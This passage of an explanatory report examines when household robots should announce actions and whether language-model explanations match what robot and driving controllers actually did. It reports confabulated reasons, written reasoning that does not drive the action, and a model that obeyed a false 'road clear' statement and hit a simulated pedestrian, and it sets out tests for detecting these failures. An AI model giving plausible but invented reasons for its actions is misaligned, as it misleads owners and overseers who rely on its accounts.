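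| Says ten words and waits three seconds for approval | 140 seconds | 47% |
| Gives a 25-word reason, as long as Zhu's | 200 seconds | 67% |
| Says two words before every dish | 16 seconds | 5% |
| Says ten words before three unusual dishes | 12 seconds | 4% |

The robot could avoid the delay by talking while it reaches for the dish. Each dish takes 15 seconds on average, so an owner who hears a four-second sentence and needs a second to react can still stop the robot before the bowl is in the rack. This wouldn't be safe for a pan of hot oil, because moving it is the danger. The owner would still have to listen for 80 seconds every evening.

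If announcing every dish prevented one breakage in 50 evenings, the owner would wait 67 minutes in total to save one dish. Announcing only three dishes an evening would reduce the wait to ten minutes, provided the one that would have broken was among them.

Wang and colleagues propose explaining the actions that will surprise the user. In their survey, each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds that someone wanted an explanation by 3.3. The probability rose less steeply. The fitted curve gives about 42% for people who weren't surprised at all, 71% for those one point higher and 89% for those in the middle of the scale. People who weren't surprised still often wanted an explanation, but every situation in the survey involved an action chosen to be unexpected.

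The software keeps a list of the actions that the user expects to follow each action. If the robot's next action isn't on the list, the robot explains the action and adds it. A robot with eight kinds of action has 64 possible pairs of consecutive actions, so it would give each user at most 64 explanations. At four seconds each, these would take just over four minutes, about as long as announcing every dish for three evenings.

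The list can be wrong about what the owner knows, for example if the owner was out of the room during an explanation or has forgotten it since. It also doesn't account for repetition. The robot explains why it set a glass down the first time one slips, but gives no explanation by the twentieth time, when a worn finger pad may be to blame.

Surprise is also a poor predictor of harm. Picking up a bowl and putting it in the rack is the dishes robot's most familiar sequence, so under a rule based on surprise it would load the wooden salad bowl without announcing it, even though this could damage the bowl. The robot should therefore also announce any step that could do lasting damage to an object it hasn't handled before. The announcement for the salad bowl would take four seconds and be needed only once.

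## Does the explanation match what the robot's controller did?

To be useful, an announcement about the salad bowl has to match what the robot then does, and an answer to "why?" has to give the real reason. Language models make this harder to judge because they can write a fluent reason for almost anything. They sometimes confabulate, which means they invent a reason to fit what happened.

### A plausible reason and the real one

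Suppose the dishes robot is carrying the blue bowl to the rack when the bowl bumps against the tap. The fast layer detects the contact and lowers the arm to the counter within a few hundredths of a second. The slow layer, the only part that can produce words, receives its next camera image when the arm is already on its way down. When the owner asks why the robot put the bowl on the counter, it answers that the rack was full, a reason the slow layer produced to fit the image. The owner believes it because the rack does look full.

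The answer about the rack is plausible but not faithful. A faithful explanation names what actually caused the action, such as "I felt a bump." Both answers sound short and sensible, so the owner can't tell by listening which one is faithful. The difference shows the next evening, when the owner empties the rack first and the robot puts the bowl on the counter again because the tap is still in the way.

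An explanation can leave out nearly all the detail and still be faithful, as "Something was in the way" does. The IEEE draft requires information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the behaviour, which would allow this answer but not the one about the rack.

### Giving each part its own explainer

One remedy is to draw the explanation from the part of the robot that did the thing. Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026), in *HEXAR*, built such a system for TIAGo, a service robot that they set up to help in a home. They gave its task planner and each of its four skills a separate explainer, using a method that suited the part:

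- For navigation, a language model reads the log after other software has removed repetitive entries.
- For asking a person for help, a causal model works out what would have had to be different for the request to succeed.
- For recommending a pizza, a standard technique called LIME ranks the ingredients by how much they affected the choice.
- For speech, a fixed sentence reports that the robot ran out of time before it finished talking.
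- For the planner, a language model receives the instruction, the plan and the status of each step.

A selector determines which explainer answers. If a skill has failed or the plan is invalid, it automatically selects the explainer for that part. Otherwise, a language model selects one based on the question.

The researchers created 20 situations, such as a robot that couldn't drive because it was plugged into its charger. They recorded three runs of each and asked three questions about every run, which gave 180 answers. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that read all the logs, and with a version that ran all five explainers and merged the results.

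| | HEXAR | One language model | All explainers merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the real cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Included something false | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Named the real cause and nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time to answer | 1.7 seconds | 7.9 seconds | 10.1 seconds |

The merged version usually identified the cause, but made it hard to find among invented claims. The language model had more material to summarise, and so more chances to make mistakes. When the robot was charging, for example, the explanation correctly gave that as the reason but also said, falsely, that the plan had been wrong.

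Three of the researchers marked the answers without knowing which system produced them, and they almost always agreed. HEXAR's error rate is low enough to be useful, but an owner who asked one such question every evening would still hear something false about once a fortnight, compared with about twice a week from the single language model.

These conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers had caused every problem themselves and each one belonged to a named, logged part of the software. A learned policy that handles all the dishes may have no such parts to attach explainers to. Love and colleagues also warn that the explanations depend on the information the robot makes available. If the dishes robot's fast layer doesn't log the bump, and no step counts as failed, the selector might well send the owner's question to the planner's explainer, which would look for a reason in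 the plan.

### Rewriting facts the robot has stored

Another approach restricts the language model to rewording facts. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) store what a robot has done in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and relations with logical rules for drawing conclusions. Software retrieves the relevant facts as stilted but correct sentences, and a language model makes them shorter and easier to read.

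The test used 18 runs of a task in which a robot arm and a person inspected 12 metal cases. For each run, the robot stored the time taken, the number of inspections and how often it was unsure. Comparing every run with every other gave 153 pairs. At the most detailed level, the retrieved text averaged 1,789 words, about 12 minutes of speech. The language model cut this to 132 words, or less than a minute of speech, and raised the standard readability score from 48 to 85.

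It is less certain whether the short version was still true. The researchers measured the similarity of the two texts by counting shared words, and the scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. But "plan A is cheaper than plan B" and "plan B is cheaper than plan A" contain exactly the same words, so this measure would give them a perfect score despite their opposite meanings. The language model started from correct facts, which makes invention less likely, but nothing checked each answer against those facts.

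A correct explanation can also mislead. The system labels a value typical if it falls in the narrowest range that covers about 68% of past runs, and labels a run typical only if all three of its values are typical. If the values varied independently, only about 31% of runs (0.68³) would count as typical, so a robot could correctly report that most of its runs were atypical.

These explanations also compare runs without giving causes. The dishes robot could report that tonight took nine minutes instead of the usual five and that it set down four bowls on the way. That would give the owner good reason to investigate, but the report wouldn't mention the tap. Generating an answer took 10 to 20 seconds, which is acceptable for an evening report but slow for a conversation.

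### Robots that write before they act

Some vision-language-action models write out their reasoning before the robot moves, as many chatbots do before they answer. One of them, DeepThinkVLA, takes images from two cameras and writes a few sentences on where things are, what the robot is holding and what to do next. It then computes ten movements from the images, the instruction and this text, and repeats the process.

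The model writes the text before the robot moves, and the text feeds into the movement, so it could be a cause of the movement, unlike an answer composed afterwards. But the images also feed into the movement, so the text may not affect it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, therefore separate functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Writing the text may improve the robot's performance without explaining its actions.

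Sometimes the mismatch is obvious. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that correctly wrote that it had to pick up the soup, then grasped the cream cheese. On familiar tasks its written plans were always right, and most failures came from the movements. The paper's method generates several possible movement sequences, simulates each one, and runs the one whose result best matches the text. This raised success on familiar tasks by 8%. It also makes the text a cause of the robot's behavior, because the text determines which sequence runs. However, the method relies on predicting what each movement would do, which is harder in a real kitchen than in a simulator.

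Foutter and colleagues instead trained a driving model to be consistent. A second model checked five links, including whether the description fitted the camera image and whether the planned path fitted the stated reason. When trained only to predict accurate paths, the driving model passed all five checks in 43% of test scenes. Rewarding consistency raised this to 61% but increased path error by about 4%. They point out that a model could pass every check and still compute its path without using the text.

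### Does changing the words change the action?

Researchers test whether the text matters by editing it, keeping everything else the same and watching what the robot does. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, did this with DeepThinkVLA on simulated household tasks. The model succeeded in 86% of 100 runs with its own text. Its success rate was 89% with correct text, 90% with gibberish, 91% with no text, and 91% with instructions such as "grasp" and "release" swapped. None of these differences is statistically significant, but with 100 runs, the test could have missed an effect of up to about ten points.

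They also compared the model's text with the robot's finger movements. When the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the fingers moved that way during the next ten movements in 9% of cases, moved the opposite way in 15%, and hardly moved in the other 76%. Some of the cases with little movement may not be mismatches, since a robot can write "grasp the pot" while its hand is still approaching. The opposite movements are harder to explain this way.

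The text does have some effect, however. Editing it changed between 19% and 27% of the gripper commands, though not in the direction that the words called for. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found that correct reasoning restored 47.8 percentage points of the success that DeepThinkVLA had lost to a wrong instruction, on tasks where the scene alone doesn't reveal the goal. The two results are compatible because the text seems to matter when it contains information that the model can't get elsewhere, such as which object to use. A statement about whether the hand is open adds little to what the cameras show.

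Most of the other evidence comes from driving models, which are easier to test because a planned path can be measured in metres. Researchers have found that these models' words can match their actions without influencing them. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber, 2026) studied the model ORION, whose stated intention to speed up or slow down agreed with its driving 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation. The researchers then shuffled the words of a text that had made ORION plan a shorter path. The effect was nearly the same, with the shuffled text shortening the path by 0.43 metres and the original by 0.44. Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres. ORION's words and driving agreed because both responded to the same images.

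The opposite happened with NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. Its words matched its driving less often, yet inserting text about a car ahead made it travel 20 metres less in about six seconds. The simulator looked unlike the real roads the model had trained on, which probably made it rely on the text more than usual, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of the effect as an upper limit.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used recordings of real drives and a stricter comparison. Any change of wording can change a model's output, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. Reversing or replacing Alpamayo 1.5's stated decision still moved its path, by 14% to 19% as much as blanking out its cameras did. But when it wrote that it would go left or right, it ended up on that side in only 71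 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. Road layout may account for some of this, because a car that edges left on a right-hand bend still finishes to the right.

| Model | Do the words match the action? | Does their meaning influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| ORION | Mostly, for speed | No clear sign |
| AutoVLA | Left or right in 187 of 202 scenes | A little, but deleting the text matters more |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Left or right in 71 of 155 scenes | Yes, in most tests |
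| DeepThinkVLA | Grasp or release in 9% of cases | For the choice of object, but not reliably for the grip |

By contrast, the benchmark *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning has no measurable influence on its path, and calls the text "functionally decorative". The results may differ partly because removing the text is a different test from contradicting it. Manalu and colleagues found that deleting the text changed the path no more than paraphrasing it did, but changing its meaning had a clear effect. A model may therefore follow its text when the text is wrong, even if it can plan a path without it.

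### What the writing costs in time

Writing out reasoning takes far longer than sending a motion command. For driving models that reason before they act, the 2026 paper *Devil is in Narrow Policy* lists delays of 1.57 seconds for one model and 1.31 to 9.31 seconds for versions of AutoVLA. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 18 metres in 1.31 seconds. Checking the text adds to the delay. Karnik and colleagues built a monitor that steers a model away from false statements as it writes, which increased Alpamayo 1.5's computing time by about 81%, to 2.3 seconds a step.

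The dishes robot takes 1.57 seconds to write a reason, so it would need 50 minutes to write one for each of the 1,920 choices its slow layer makes in a four-minute chore. Writing one for each of 61 actions would add about a minute and a half if the robot waited for the text. If it kept moving, it would be acting on an older text, and anything the fast layer did in the meantime would have no written reason.

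### Tests that a developer could run

The most direct test is to change the stated cause and see whether the behaviour changes. Marfil and colleagues describe three levels of causal understanding, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie call seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing that the robot often puts bowls on the counter when the rack is full doesn't establish that the rack is the reason, so the developer has to change how full the rack is and check whether the robot still puts them there.

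Suppose the robot sets the blue bowl down in 18 of 20 trials when the rack is full and the tap is in the way. It still does so in 17 of 20 when the rack is empty, but in only two of 20 when the rack is full and the tap is swung aside. The explanation "the rack was full" is therefore wrong. The developer should also change something irrelevant, such as the colour of the tablecloth, to see how much the behaviour varies anyway. If a full rack and a badly placed tap would each be enough to make the robot set the bowl down, removing just one of them will change nothing, so some trials should remove both.

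With a learned policy, the developer can test an explanation by editing the camera image instead of changing the physical scene. Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a driving model had given as its reason. The model's new explanation never mentioned the object, but its new path didn't always match the new explanation. Foutter and colleagues added hazards, such as a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. Their own model recognised the hazard and changed its path for that reason in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. Both rates are very low, and the difference is only about two scenes, which is weak evidence that either model is better.

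As an easier test, the developer can compare the answer with the decision log, splitting the answer into separate claims and looking each one up. If the object list for 19:42 shows three free places in the rack, the answer is false. Timing can also rule out a reason. If the arm began to descend at 19:42:03.10 and the slow layer chose "set the bowl down" at 19:42:03.25, that choice can't have started the movement. The log has to be independent of the explanation. If a language model wrote the answer from the log, agreement shows only that the model copied correctly. Even a true statement about the rack may not be why the robot set the bowl down.

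The quickest test is to ask the same question in different words. The questions put to HEXAR ranged from "What happened?" to "Why did it take you so long?" Its selector made its only mistake on "Why didn't you go to the living room?", when the robot's plan had left out that trip. The selector chose the navigation explainer, which answered that it didn't have enough information. That answer is better than an invented reason. A developer can also ask leading questions, such as "Was it because the rack was full?" and "Was it because of the cat?", since a robot that agrees with both is inventing at least one reason.

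Even a single answer can contradict itself. Nguyen and colleagues found this in 14% of the 126 ORION texts they checked by hand. But consistent answers may all be wrong in the same way, so checking for contradictions can show that an explainer is bad but not that it is good.

### Is a rough account good enough for the owner?

Some would argue that requiring an explanation to match what the controller did is too strict for a household robot. Wortham and Theodorou judge a mental model only by whether it predicts the robot's behaviour, and AutoVLA's text does well by that standard. The direction it stated was right in 93% of the scenes from one dataset, even though changing the meaning of the text barely affected the car's path. A pedestrian who wants to know which way the car will turn doesn't need to know how the model produced the text.

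There is also a safety argument for keeping a model's text from affecting its actions. When Nguyen and colleagues gave Alpamayo 1.5 a false statement that the road was clear, the simulated car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, though it still stopped every time for a car blocking the lane. A model whose text doesn't affect its actions can't make this kind of error, but its text is useless as an explanation.

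The counterargument is that people act on the reasons they are given. An owner who hears that the rack was full will empty it. In LeMasurier and colleagues' experiment with the screw bin, even a true but incomplete explanation misled people, and a false one would probably do no better. The false reason about the rack may also seem correct for months, long enough for the owner to learn to trust it. Neither Love's group nor Olivares-Alarcos's has tested its explanations on users, so we can only guess how much harm this would do in a home.

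Rough accounts are much easier to justify for forecasts than for reasons. If the robot announces that it is about to load the glasses, the owner can see within seconds whether it does, and a record of how often such announcements come true is all the evidence they need. The owner can't check a reason such as "because the rack was full" in the same way. A maker should let the robot give reasons only for the kinds of behaviour where those reasons have passed the tests above. Otherwise the robot should say that it doesn't know the cause, as it should when a bowl slips. If the robot says it can't tell why it put the blue bowl down, the owner may watch the next attempt and see the bowl hit the tap.
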